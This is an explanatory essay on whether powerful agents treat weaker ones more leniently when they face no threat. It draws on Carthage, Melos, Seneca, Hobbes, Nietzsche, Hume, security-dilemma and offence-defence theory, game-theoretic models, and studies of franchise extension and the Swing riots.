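# Does the absence of threat make powerful agents more lenient toward weaker ones?

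## What counts as threat, power and leniency

Powerful agents often harm weaker ones, and a common explanation is that they fear the weak will strike first or grow dangerous later. If fear explains most of the harm, a powerful agent with nothing to fear should be gentler. Political writers have argued over this since antiquity, and economists, psychologists, biologists and international relations scholars have each tested some part of it. In this debate, an agent is anything that chooses between actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, an animal, a government or a piece of software. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study the question because they want to know whether a system far more capable than people would have reason to harm people who could not harm it.

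In 149 BC, Carthaginian envoys put a version of the claim to two Roman consuls. Carthage, a trading city on the coast of what is now Tunisia, had lost two long wars to Rome. The fullest surviving account of what followed is Appian's *Punic Wars*, written some three centuries later. Appian writes that the Roman Senate publicly promised Carthage would keep its freedom and its African lands if it sent 300 children of its noblest families as hostages and obeyed the consuls, but privately told the consuls to carry out secret instructions. The Carthaginians sent the children. The consul Censorinus then asked why people who sincerely wanted peace needed weapons, and they handed over 2,000 catapults and armour for 200,000 men. Once these were in the Roman camp, Censorinus told the Carthaginians that Rome meant to raze their city and ordered them to leave it and settle at least ten miles from the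 sea.

Rome already held Carthage's ships, arms and elephants when a Carthaginian envoy named Banno asked, "What fear can you have of Carthage?" His plea failed, and the Carthaginians went home and fought. They resisted for three years, according to Dickinson College Commentaries, an online series of annotated classical texts. Roman troops breached the walls in 146 BC. After six days of house-to-house fighting, 50,000 people surrendered, and the Romans sold them into slavery.

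Ancient historians composed the speeches in their books, so Banno's words are better evidence of how people argued about power than of what anyone said that day. Modern historians disagree about why Rome wanted the war. Some point to greed for loot and glory, some to fear of a commercial rival, and others to Roman politicians who found it useful to present Carthage as a threat, whatever its real strength. Banno's argument works only if the enemy is motivated by fear. It also leaves out what the Carthaginians had just learned, that the weapons that made them frightening had also made them harder to attack.

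### Threat, leverage and care

Threat is the harm a weaker party could do to a stronger one, now or later, weighted by how likely it is. A one-in-ten chance of damage worth 50 is a threat of 5. Possible later harm counts even if the weaker party is harmless now. Carthage had little military power in the 150s BC, but its trade was flourishing. The senator Cato saw the city's recovery while on an embassy there and pressed for its destruction. A Roman could think Carthage was harmless at the time but would be dangerous to his grandchildren.

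Leverage is anything the weaker party can use to make the stronger one worse off for treating it badly. Some leverage comes from being able to inflict losses, through an army, a city wall, or an ally who will come to help. The rest comes from dependence, when the stronger party needs something that the weaker one supplies and can withhold.

The standard definition of dependence comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants what B provides, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. A labourer whom the employer can easily replace therefore has almost no leverage, however good the work. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. On this account, a person has power only in relation to someone else, and may dominate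 one neighbour while deferring to another. Emerson's notion of dependence is wide enough to cover most forms of power. The narrower sense, needing what the other supplies, is more useful here because it keeps the weak party's usefulness separate from its ability to retaliate.

Threat and cost-imposing leverage are easy to confuse because the same weapons often provide both. Threat concerns what the weak might do if the strong leave them alone, while cost-imposing leverage concerns what they can do once the strong mistreat them. A city wall provides plenty of leverage but hardly any threat. A missile on an open launch pad is a serious threat because it can do great damage if its owner fires first, but it provides little leverage because it can do no damage if the enemy destroys it on the ground.

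Care is the weight the stronger party gives to the weaker party's welfare for its own sake. A king who feeds his peasants because healthy peasants pay more tax depends on them. He cares about them if he would feed them even at a loss. Indifference is the absence of both care and hostility. An indifferent agent will not go out of its way to hurt anyone, but it will not give up anything to avoid hurting them.

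### Four kinds of leniency

Leniency means doing less harm to a weaker party, or taking less from it, than one could, so a neighbour who steals nothing because they are too weak to steal is not being lenient. The word covers at least four kinds of conduct: not attacking, taking less, punishing less and giving more.

The oldest discussions dealt only with punishment. *On Clemency*, which the Roman philosopher Seneca addressed to the young emperor Nero, defines mercy as "gentleness shown by a powerful man in fixing the punishment of a weaker one". Seneca also limits cruelty to punishment, so he calls killing strangers who have done nothing ferocity, or madness. He makes a good case that security makes a ruler milder when punishing. Vengeance either compensates the injured party or protects it from further injury, and a prince is too rich to need the compensation and too plainly powerful to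 need the protection. Seneca even urges less severity toward humble people because they are so easy to overcome. But this reasoning applies only to revenge. If a prince wants a subject's farm, the ease of overcoming the subject makes taking it more attractive.

India's treatment of the Sentinelese, a people of the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, shows that different measures of threat and leniency can give very different results. The Sentinelese live by hunting, fishing and gathering on North Sentinel Island. They attack outsiders with spears and arrows, which endangers visitors but not the Indian state. In November 2018 they killed an American missionary who had paid fishermen to smuggle him ashore. Sharma, in *India Cautious as It Looks to Recover American Body*, reported that officials watched the beach from a boat and did not land, and that the authorities never investigated the islanders'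 killing of two fishermen in 2006. Anthropologists used to visit with gifts of coconuts and bananas, but had stopped years before the missionary's death. India was therefore about as lenient as a state can be in not attacking or punishing the islanders, though it had become less generous in giving to them. Fewer visits may still be kinder to an isolated people with little immunity to outside diseases.

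The Shompen, about 237 hunter-gatherers on Great Nicobar, are no threat to India, but their island lies about 40 nautical miles from the main east–west shipping route and has a bay more than 20 metres deep. The government plans to build a container port, an airport, a power plant and a township there. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Great Nicobar Project* (2026), the state will remove 73.07 square kilometres from the tribal reserve, add 76.98 elsewhere, and displace nobody. *India's Planned Project Described as Ecocide* (2025) describes an open letter in which international scholars told India's president that the project amounts to genocide, because it would destroy the Shompen's ecology and invade their habitat. According to Mongabay India's *Green tribunal rules in favour of Great Nicobar Island project* (2026), the National Green Tribunal let the project's environmental clearance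 stand in early 2026.

The dispute is over whether India is taking from the Shompen; nobody alleges that it is sending soldiers against them or punishing them. The answer depends on what is measured. The reserve grows by almost four square kilometres, but the Shompen may be able to gather less from forest they know. India treats the Sentinelese differently, though both peoples are small and harmless. The value of the land is an obvious possible reason, but not the only one, since the Sentinelese also drive visitors off and the Shompen case involves defence as well as trade.

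Evidence about one kind of leniency may not apply to another. Across thousands of decisions by more than 1,400 people, those who paid to benefit others in one game tended to do so in other games and months later, but they were neither more nor less willing to punish people who broke a norm. An experiment in which secure players punish less therefore does not show whether they would also take less.

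### A rule for when the strong attack

A simple rule puts these terms together. It is a device for keeping accounts, with invented numbers, and makes no claim to describe how anyone actually decides. The strong party attacks when

loot + harm averted > cost of attacking + supplies + care.

Loot is the value of what the strong party can seize. Harm averted is the threat that an attack would remove. Supplies are what the weak provide and would stop providing if attacked, so this term measures how much the strong party depends on them. Care is how much the strong party would count the suffering of the weak as its own loss, and it is zero if the strong party is indifferent.

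Suppose the weak disarm. This reduces the threat, meaning the harm an attack would avert, which favours peace, but it also reduces the losses from attacking, which favours war. If the other terms stay the same, disarmament makes an attack more attractive when those losses fall by more than the threat does, and less attractive when they fall by less. The rule does not determine which falls more. In both cases below, supplies and care are worth 1 each.

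| Case | Loot | Harm averted | Cost of attacking | For attacking | Against | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, armed | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | attack |
| A, disarmed | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | spare |
| B, armed | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | spare |
| B, disarmed | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | attack |

In case A, the weak party is dangerous and has little worth stealing. Disarming it lowers the threat it poses by 6 and its protection from attack by 4.5, and the strong party no longer wants a war. In case B, the weak party is rich and was never very dangerous, so the same disarmament lowers the threat by only 1 but still lowers its protection by 4.5. Banno argued as though Carthage were in case A.

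The outcome in Case A also depends on the strong party caring about the weak one. If care is set at zero, the strong party attacks even after the disarmament, because attacking yields 2 and holding back yields 1.5. Once the threat has gone and the strong party would lose almost nothing by attacking, its decision depends on whether the loot outweighs supplies plus care. An indifferent party that needs nothing from the weak will then attack for any loot that covers its small remaining losses.

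The rule treats every quantity as known, but the Romans seem to have misjudged how hard it would be to take Carthage. They had just stripped the city of its catapults, but it still had its walls and held out for three years. The rule also assumes that disarming changes only two of the terms. The senator Scipio Nasica opposed the war because he thought fear of a strong Carthage kept the Roman common people in order. On that view, the threat itself benefited Rome, and disarming Carthage removed that benefit.

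### When both sides choose

The rule has a single decision-maker, whereas in most conflicts each side acts on a guess about the other. Game theory is the usual tool for studying such situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes it as the study of how the interacting choices of rational players produce outcomes, possibly ones that no player intended. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome, a number for how much that player values the result. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own, though it need not be good for anyone. Whether people behave as the theory predicts is an open question, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes, so experiments matter as much as models.

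The economists Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, built a game that is a close relative of the rule above. Two groups decide again and again whether to stay peaceful or attack, and the first attack ends the peace for good. With invented numbers, one group's payoffs might look like this, where 10 is the value of lasting peace:

| | Other side stays peaceful | Other side attacks |
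|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 10 | 1 |
| Attack | 8 | 5 |

If the other group has the same payoffs, the game has two equilibria. Both groups can stay peaceful, since attacking would lower a group's payoff from 10 to 8, or both can attack, since holding back would lower it from 5 to 1. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the gain from attacking a peaceful neighbour the predatory incentive (here 8 − 10, a loss of 2) and the gain from attacking an aggressive one the preemptive incentive (5 − 1, or 4). If both groups know all the payoffs for certain, only the predatory incentive matters, and peace can last as long as neither group gains by breaking it.

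A little doubt about how the other side values peace adds a second condition for keeping the peace. Each group must still lose by breaking it, but the product of their losses must now also exceed the product of their preemptive incentives. Here the losses multiply to 2 × 2 = 4 and the incentives to 4 × 4 = 16, so both groups attack, although neither would gain by attacking a neighbour it trusted.

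If one group is overwhelmingly strong, it hardly matters who moves first, so both preemptive incentives shrink toward zero, say to 0.5 for the strong group and 0.1 for the weak. If a surprise attack is worth 9 to the strong group and 1 to the weak, their losses from breaking the peace are 1 and 9. The product of these losses is 9, well above 0.05, the product of the preemptive incentives. Peace therefore holds between these unequal groups, although it failed between equals, so the mathematics supports this part of the case for security.

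In that example, though, the weak group still has its weapons. If it gives them up and an easy conquest becomes worth 11 to the strong group, peace is no longer an equilibrium even with perfect information. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that the weaker side must keep enough arms to make predation unattractive. Their formula allows an exception when peace is worth more to the strong group than the whole prize of conquest. The model has no term for care, and it treats each side's strength as fixed.

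### Three views

There are three competing views of what protects the weak from harm by the strong. On the first, fear causes most of this harm, often through a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. Supporters of this view expect leniency once the threat is gone. On the second, only the ability to hit back protects the weak, so disarming leaves them exposed. On the third, usefulness protects the weak, because a ruler with an encompassing interest, meaning a large enough stake in what its subjects produce, will not ruin them whether or not they can fight.

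The disagreement is largely about facts. It concerns how much of the harm that strong parties do comes from fear and how much from the wish for gain, how much protection a weak party loses when it loses the means to attack, and how easily the strong can replace what the weak supply. People and animals with unchecked power may show some care for those beneath them, or none, and this may differ between attacking, taking, punishing and giving. A weak party whose power will grow also faces a commitment problem because it cannot credibly promise not to use that power later, so its weakness today may not reassure anyone.

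## The view that fear makes the strong harsh

The view that fear makes the strong harsh is the most hopeful of the three for the weak, because it implies that a strong party will stop hurting them once it feels safe. The arguments for it come from philosophers who wrote about punishment and conquest, and from a theory of war that political scientists developed after 1945.

### Seneca, Hobbes and Nietzsche

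Besides claiming that a prince is too powerful to need revenge, Seneca spends much of *On Clemency* arguing that mercy makes a ruler safer. People hate tyrants because they fear them, he writes, and tyrants, knowing this, try to frighten people more. Each cruelty makes new enemies, whom the tyrant can hold down only with further cruelty. Seneca's example of a way out is the emperor Augustus, who had already punished several conspirators when he learned that a nobleman named Cinna planned to kill him. Augustus's wife Livia pointed out that severity had not stopped the plots. Augustus pardoned Cinna and later made him consul, and according to Seneca nobody plotted against him again.

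The story fits the fear view badly in one respect, since Augustus used leniency to remove a threat he still faced. Seneca also knew that a ruler who can crush any single subject may have reason to fear all of them together. He recalls that the Senate once considered making slaves wear distinctive clothes, until senators realised what might happen if the slaves began to count their masters. Nero never became as safe as the prince in Seneca's argument. In AD 65, after a conspiracy against him, Nero ordered Seneca to commit suicide.

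The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), named three causes of quarrel. Competition leads people to attack for gain, diffidence (distrust of others) for safety, and glory over slights to their reputation. Hobbes thought that where no government keeps order, a frightened person's most reasonable course is to subdue others first, until nobody else is strong enough to be dangerous and fear no longer gives a reason to attack.

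Removing the fear would still leave gain and glory as motives for attack. Hobbes describes an attack in which the victim's weakness is the attraction. If someone plants crops and builds a good house where an invader has "no more to fear than another man's single power", others will probably band together to take the crops, and perhaps the owner's life or liberty too. Hobbes's people are also near equals, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with accomplices. Nobody in his chapter on quarrels is safe from everyone else, so the chapter cannot settle how such a person would behave.

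The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche came closer to that case in the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887). A weak community, he argues, treats a lawbreaker as an enemy because one crime can endanger everyone. As the community grows more powerful, the same crime matters less, so it begins to shield offenders from their victims' anger, lets them make amends, and softens its penal law. The harsh penalties return if the community is in danger again. Nietzsche compares the community to a creditor who grows more humane as he grows richer, and he imagines a society powerful enough to ask "What do my parasites matter to me?" and let offenders go free.

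That question expresses indifference to an injury and no goodwill toward the person who caused it. A rich man who does not bother to collect a small debt may not care about the debtor at all, and he may still evict the debtor's family if he wants their house. Elsewhere in the essay, Nietzsche writes that creditors enjoyed using their power on someone powerless, and that creditors of low rank enjoyed it most. Just before the passage on penal law, he compares early punishment to the treatment of a "disarmed and cast-down enemy" who has lost every claim to mercy. He clearly did not think harmlessness was enough to protect anyone. In the preface to the same book, he traces justice to a settlement between approximately equal powers, an account that leaves the powerless with no settlement to appeal to.

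### The security dilemma

Hobbes's frightened people attack even though many of them would rather live quietly. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist John Herz (1950) built this into a general theory of any groups that live side by side without a common government. Each group worries that others will attack or dominate it, so it acquires more power. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep acquiring power. Herz called this the security dilemma.

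Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. States usually have no equivalent of the bars a householder can put on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so German colonies and trade were vulnerable to it whether or not Britain meant any harm.

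*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) discusses how beliefs about motives can start a spiral of hostility between states that want only security. Suppose state A buys weapons because it fears B. If B thinks A may already know that B is no threat, B will suspect that A wants the weapons for conquest. B then arms in reply, and A, knowing its own purpose was defensive, takes this as a sign of B's bad intentions. Jervis found the same reasoning in a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Strong states may be especially prone to this mistake, because they find it hard to believe that anyone sees them as dangerous.

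Jervis's best evidence that safety makes states milder is the contrast between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could ignore small wars and revolutions on the Continent and wait for an aggressor to reveal its plans before acting. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that a revolution abroad would spread to its own territory, so its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in smaller states' internal affairs. British leaders rejected that doctrine. The comparison supports the fear view within Europe, but in the same years Britain fought and defeated the Marathas in India. Britain left weaker states alone where it had little to gain from interfering.

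### A first-strike game

Game theory can separate the two motives. Suppose two armed neighbours must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold or to strike. One side's payoffs are below, and the other side's are the same.

| | Other side holds | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Strike | 2 | 1 |

As in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's game, peace is the best result for both sides, and the worst result for either is to be struck while holding back. Jervis uses this type of game, which theorists call a Stag Hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

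Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds. Holding is worth 3 if the other side holds and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 3*p* on average. Striking is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding is better when *p* is above one half. At 60 percent confidence, holding is worth 1.8 and striking 1.6, but at 40 percent, holding is worth 1.2 and striking 1.4. A rumour that lowers confidence from 60 to 40 percent is therefore enough to start a war that neither side wants, and each side also has to worry that the other has heard the rumour.

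If the other side cannot strike, *p* equals 1 and holding wins by 3 to 2, which is the fear view in its purest form. Nikita Khrushchev used the same logic during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. While offering to withdraw his missiles, he assured President Kennedy that the Soviet leaders understood they could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis reads this as Khrushchev telling Kennedy that he had no need to strike first.

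Strong defences can remove the reason to strike first, just as a harmless neighbour can. Suppose a side that holds while the other strikes now gets 1 instead of 0, because its defences absorb the blow. Holding is then worth 1 + 2*p*, which is more than the 1 + *p* from striking whenever there is any chance of peace. A well-defended state can therefore be patient even with a neighbour it distrusts.

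If the payoff from striking a holder in the original table rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because someone has found gold on the neighbour's land, striking is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always exactly 1 more than holding. Striking is better whether the neighbour holds (4 against 3) or strikes (1 against 0). Making the neighbour harmless no longer brings peace, because the strong side attacks even when *p* equals 1. Thick walls don't bring peace either, since a well-protected state still prefers 4 to 3. The neighbour is equally dangerous in both games, and only the prize differs. Disarmament could raise the payoff in the same way, because it makes conquest easier.

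Jervis distinguished states that are safe because they are hard to conquer from states that are safe because they are stronger than everyone else. An island with good coastal defences can be secure without frightening anyone, but a state with overwhelming power can use its security to exploit others.

### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Whether mutual fear leads to war depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether it is easier to destroy another army and take its land or to protect one's own. The balance affects arms races, because when defence is easier, each side can answer the other's new forces with a smaller increase of its own. It also affects what frightened states do in a crisis. If armies fight best from behind their own fortifications, a state that expects an attack will dig in and wait.

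Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick and fairly easy victories, and most expected the next war to be similar. They armed heavily, and once war looked likely they were under strong pressure to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if governments had known this, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. In the 1930s Britain and France expected defence to keep its advantage and worried less about German rearmament. But Germany's government wanted more than it had and looked for tactics that would break the stalemate.

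It also matters whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress cannot be moved across a border. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours, which complicated an invasion in either direction. Most weapons are more ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Forts can also help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies once new fortifications kept France out of Germany.

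Jervis combined these two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Even contented states behave like aggressors, and first strikes are tempting | States still alarm each other, but they can usually all be fairly safe |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Aggression is possible, but its preparations give warning | Contented states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves |

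He thought that Europe before the First World War came close to the top-left world, and that most periods of history resembled the top-right one.

Later theorists have refined the account. Van Evera argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and that illusions about how easy it is are also an urgent problem. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which a moderate offensive advantage is the worst case, because states then need large, expensive forces to keep the peace, and the wars they do fight are long and destructive. With a very large offensive advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker, though a weak state can still lose everything in it.

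Jervis notes that strong defences let a small army hold off a larger one. They help a state resist its neighbours but pose little threat to them. If the neighbours leave a fortified state alone, they may do so because they have little to fear from it or because it could resist them, so such cases cannot decide between the view that fear causes the harm and the view that only the ability to resist prevents it.

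### Testing the argument

The argument that security makes the strong lenient depends on three claims: that the strong harm the weak mostly out of fear, that they become less afraid as they grow stronger, and that once they are no longer afraid, they would lose more than they gain by harming the weak.

It is hard to measure how much harm comes from fear, because fear and the hope of gain can motivate the same attack. Jervis argues that in 1914 war seemed the best way for Germany both to expand and to avoid a drastic loss of influence, so asking which its leaders wanted is partly misleading. Governments also have reason to describe their conquests as defensive. Metternich defended his supervision of the Italian states by arguing that a bad decision inside one state could disturb the peace of another.

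Power also doesn't reliably bring a feeling of safety. Once Britain had taken India, it had to think of Russia as a neighbour and keep rivals away from South Africa and later Egypt, which protected the sea route to India. The British politician Arthur Balfour complained that every few years the generals found another region to guard, and that the supposed gateways to India kept getting further away from it. Great strength can also unite other states against the strongest one, as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz pointed out in a remark quoted in *The Security Curve and International Politics*. Sebastian Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma. A great power with nothing to fear might well be gentle, but if Rosato is right, there is no historical example to check.

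A more basic problem is that the security dilemma was a theory of rivals with roughly similar strength. An empire has no reason to fear a surprise attack by a small hill tribe, so mutual fear does not obviously explain how empires treat such tribes. Defensive realists belong to the school that explains the conduct of states by the lack of any authority above them. In their view, as Taliaferro's *Security Seeking under Anarchy* summarizes it, this situation rewards expansion only under certain conditions. They can reply that leaders often expand because they wrongly believe aggression is the only way to be safe, and that the danger these leaders fear need not come from the victim. Jervis describes how states seize land on their borders as a buffer against other powers, and then need more land to protect what they have taken.

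If this reply is right, fear still causes harm, but the weak have less reason for hope. When a strong state occupies a small country to keep a rival out, being harmless does not protect the small country. Its weakness may even make occupation more likely, because it could not keep the rival out by itself. On this account, the weak could expect gentler treatment only if the strong state stopped fearing everyone, including its equals.

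Critics also object that the theory describes states that want only to be safe. Glaser calls a state "greedy" if it wants to expand for reasons other than security, and the political scientist Randall Schweller argues that where a greedy state exists, there is no security dilemma. Defensive realists answer that contented states can still fight because they are uncertain about each other's motives, and that a state can be both greedy and afraid. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) criticises analysts who classify every country as only one or the other. Reassuring a state that is both can work, because a neighbour's restraint may reduce the state's fear by more than it improves the state's chances of winning a war.

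That kind of reassurance is difficult in practice. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can safely reveal peaceful motives only when offensive and defensive weapons look different and neither has the advantage. If defence is easier, greedy states buy defensive weapons too, so buying them is little evidence of peaceful motives. The desire for gain also matters in its own right. In the political scientist James Fearon's model of arms competition, two equal states are more likely to reach a stable peace when military technology favours defence, and also when they value territory less.

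Glaser makes one exception to his case for restraint. He writes that unilateral concessions to a greedy state are always misguided when that state is already secure. Such a state has no fear for a concession to relieve, yet this is the situation in which the fear view should work best.

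## The view that only the ability to hit back restrains the strong

A secure state that still wants more best fits the second view, which holds that the strong stop only where they would lose too much by going further.

### Melos

The best-known statement of this view is in the Athenian historian Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to the Aegean island of Melos, a Spartan colony that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. The Athenian envoys told the Melians to submit and refused to discuss whether the demand was just. They said that questions of justice arise only between equally strong sides, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

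The Melians argued that attacking them would endanger Athens. Athens might itself fall one day and need the protection of fair dealing, an attack on one neutral city would turn the others into enemies, and the Spartans would come to help Melos, a Spartan colony. The Athenian envoys answered that Athens ruled the sea and that the Melians were relying on hope. The Melians fought anyway and twice captured part of the besiegers' lines, but no Spartan army came. When they surrendered, the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 settlers to take over the island.

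Melos could do Athens little direct harm, but Athens destroyed it anyway. In the dialogue, however, the Athenians say that a revolt by their own subjects worries them more than Sparta does, and that those subjects would see Melos's independence as proof that Athens was afraid to attack it. A supporter of the fear view could therefore say that Athens destroyed Melos to frighten its subjects.

The Athenians had also offered to let Melos keep its land and pay tribute as an ally, and their envoys said Athens would gain by not destroying the city. Melos lost its independence because it was weak, but the massacre came only after the Melians had resisted without enough strength to win. The speeches, like Banno's at Carthage, were written by the historian.

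### Offensive realism

The political scientist John Mearsheimer turned a similar outlook into a general theory, offensive realism, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every great power has some ability to attack, and that no state can be certain of another's intentions. A state that wants to survive should therefore gain power whenever it can do so without unacceptable losses, because it cannot know how much it will need later. On this theory, a weak state's best protections against a strong one are its own forces, difficult geography such as a wide sea, and the strong state's rivals, if they would object to the weak state's conquest.

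The envoys at Melos said that gods and men rule wherever they can. Mearsheimer argues that fear is enough to make states expand, even if they have no desire to rule. This is close to the view that fear causes most harm, but the two differ on whether power ever removes the fear, and Mearsheimer thinks it almost never does. The exception is a state that dominates its own region, which he expects to defend what it has and stop rivals from dominating other regions. Such a state might leave a harmless neighbour alone, but only after it has finished expanding.

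### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought the "laws of humanity" would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and the creatures could have no rights or property. They would have to hand over at once whatever humans wanted, with "our compassion and kindness the only check" on human power.

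This follows from Hume's account of what justice is for. He argued that people keep rules of property because the rules are useful to them, and that the rules stop applying where they are useless. Nobody would bother with property if nature supplied everything in abundance, and shipwrecked people may grab whatever will keep them afloat. Rules that protect the powerless creatures are likewise useless to humans, because breaking them never inconveniences humans.

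Hume allows, against the Athenian envoys, that the strong may hold back when nothing forces them to, because they have some care for the weak. But he holds that this care will not secure the creatures' belongings, so safety alone is not enough to produce fair treatment. Gentle usage restrains attacks and punishments, but a kind master could still take everything the creatures have, including the whole harvest, and meet Hume's standard.

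Hume thought people would owe gentleness to the powerless, but he wrote that Europeans felt so superior to the Indians that they imagined themselves in this position toward them and threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. He also thought that men in every country had enough combined strength to keep women in subjection, but that women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance through charm and persuasion and share in the rights of society. This suggests that the weak can have leverage without force if they can divide the strong.

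### Why a passing threat can win a lasting concession

If the strong yield only to pressure, the weak have reason to worry that concessions will end when the pressure does. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses a model based on this worry to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote, even though the new voters were likely to tax them.

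The model has two players, a rich elite that holds power and a poor majority. In each period, both sides first learn whether a revolution is possible. It may be impossible most of the time, perhaps because the poor are unorganised. The elite then either extends the vote permanently or keeps power and decides how much of its income to share. The poor then revolt or stay quiet. A revolution always succeeds and the elite loses everything, but some of the country's wealth is also destroyed. If the poor have the vote, they set the tax rate.

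When no revolution is possible, the elite shares nothing. The poor know this, so they discount any promise the elite makes in a crisis. The elite has this commitment problem because its power will recover once the crowds go home.

Some invented numbers show how the promise fails. Suppose a poor family earns 10 a year without help, 16 when the elite shares as much as it can, and 14 a year for ever after a revolution. The vote would bring 16 every year, so it would prevent a revolution. Suppose also that income a year from now is worth nine-tenths as much as income today. If *q* is the chance that the poor can revolt in any given year, help that comes only in years of danger is worth the same as a steady income of

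16 − 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 6.

The last part is the expected loss in later years when the danger has passed and the help of 6 stops. If the poor can revolt in one year out of ten, the formula gives about 11.1. That is less than 14, so the poor reject a one-off payment and the elite has to give them the vote. If they can revolt in eight years out of ten, the formula gives about 14.9. That is more than 14 because the poor can rely on being paid again soon, so they accept the money and the elite keeps its power.

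Surprisingly, the powerful extend the vote when the threat is rare but only make payments when it is frequent. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote even though their labour movements were weaker.

In 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the paper. Its sharp line between threats rare enough to win the vote and threats frequent enough to win only payments does not hold. With the numbers above, suppose the poor can revolt in three years out of ten. Payments alone in dangerous years are then worth about 12.2, too little to prevent a revolt. But if the poor expect to get the vote at the next crisis, accepting a payment now is worth about 15 to them, so they will wait. This tempts the elite to delay reform, but if the poor expect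 it to delay every time, they revolt. The original result still holds for very rare and very frequent threats.

Two of the model's assumptions also favour the view that only force protects the weak. The first is that the elite doesn't care about the poor, which guarantees that it gives them nothing in quiet years. The second is that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted, although France removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, two years after a revolution had won universal male suffrage.

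### Reform and unrest in England

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that British reformers in 1832, 1867 and 1884 acted under the threat of disorder. Osborne (2024) disputes some of their evidence, arguing in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misread the statements of Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform. Acemoglu and Robinson's case against rival explanations is stronger. The 1867 reform, for instance, is hard to explain as a Conservative attempt to win elections, because it enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the towns, where the party was weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties. The Conservatives then lost the election of 1868.

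Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested this idea using the Swing riots, in which farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines across much of England. Most of the riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was close to a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs and Radicals supported and most Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies.

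Each additional riot nearby was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the reformers' share of a constituency's seats, after controlling for earlier election results, patronage and the local economy. The reformers' average share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 percent. By this estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to about 48.1 percent, accounting for a little under two-fifths of the increase. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect, and the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots. This makes it less likely that labourers simply rioted in places that already favoured reform.

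The unrest began in the Kent village of Sevenoaks and spread along the roads, so Aidt and Franck also used each constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks to help predict how many riots it saw. That distance should not otherwise have affected how its voters behaved. This method gave a much larger effect, about 2.5 points per riot. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the two estimates differ because the analysis ignored differences in how constituencies responded and treated each extra riot as having the same effect. The smaller estimate is safer to rely on. Election results also don't show why people voted as they did, so they cannot separate voters who feared a revolution from voters whom the riots had persuaded that the country was badly governed.

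The threat from the rioting labourers helped to win the 1832 Act, but the labourers did not get the vote. Whigs and Tories agreed on using force against them, and troops put the riots down. The Act gave the vote to people with some property, raising the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. Many in the elite feared that radical politicians would lead the rural and urban poor in a joint uprising, and a limited reform could keep respectable people from joining it.

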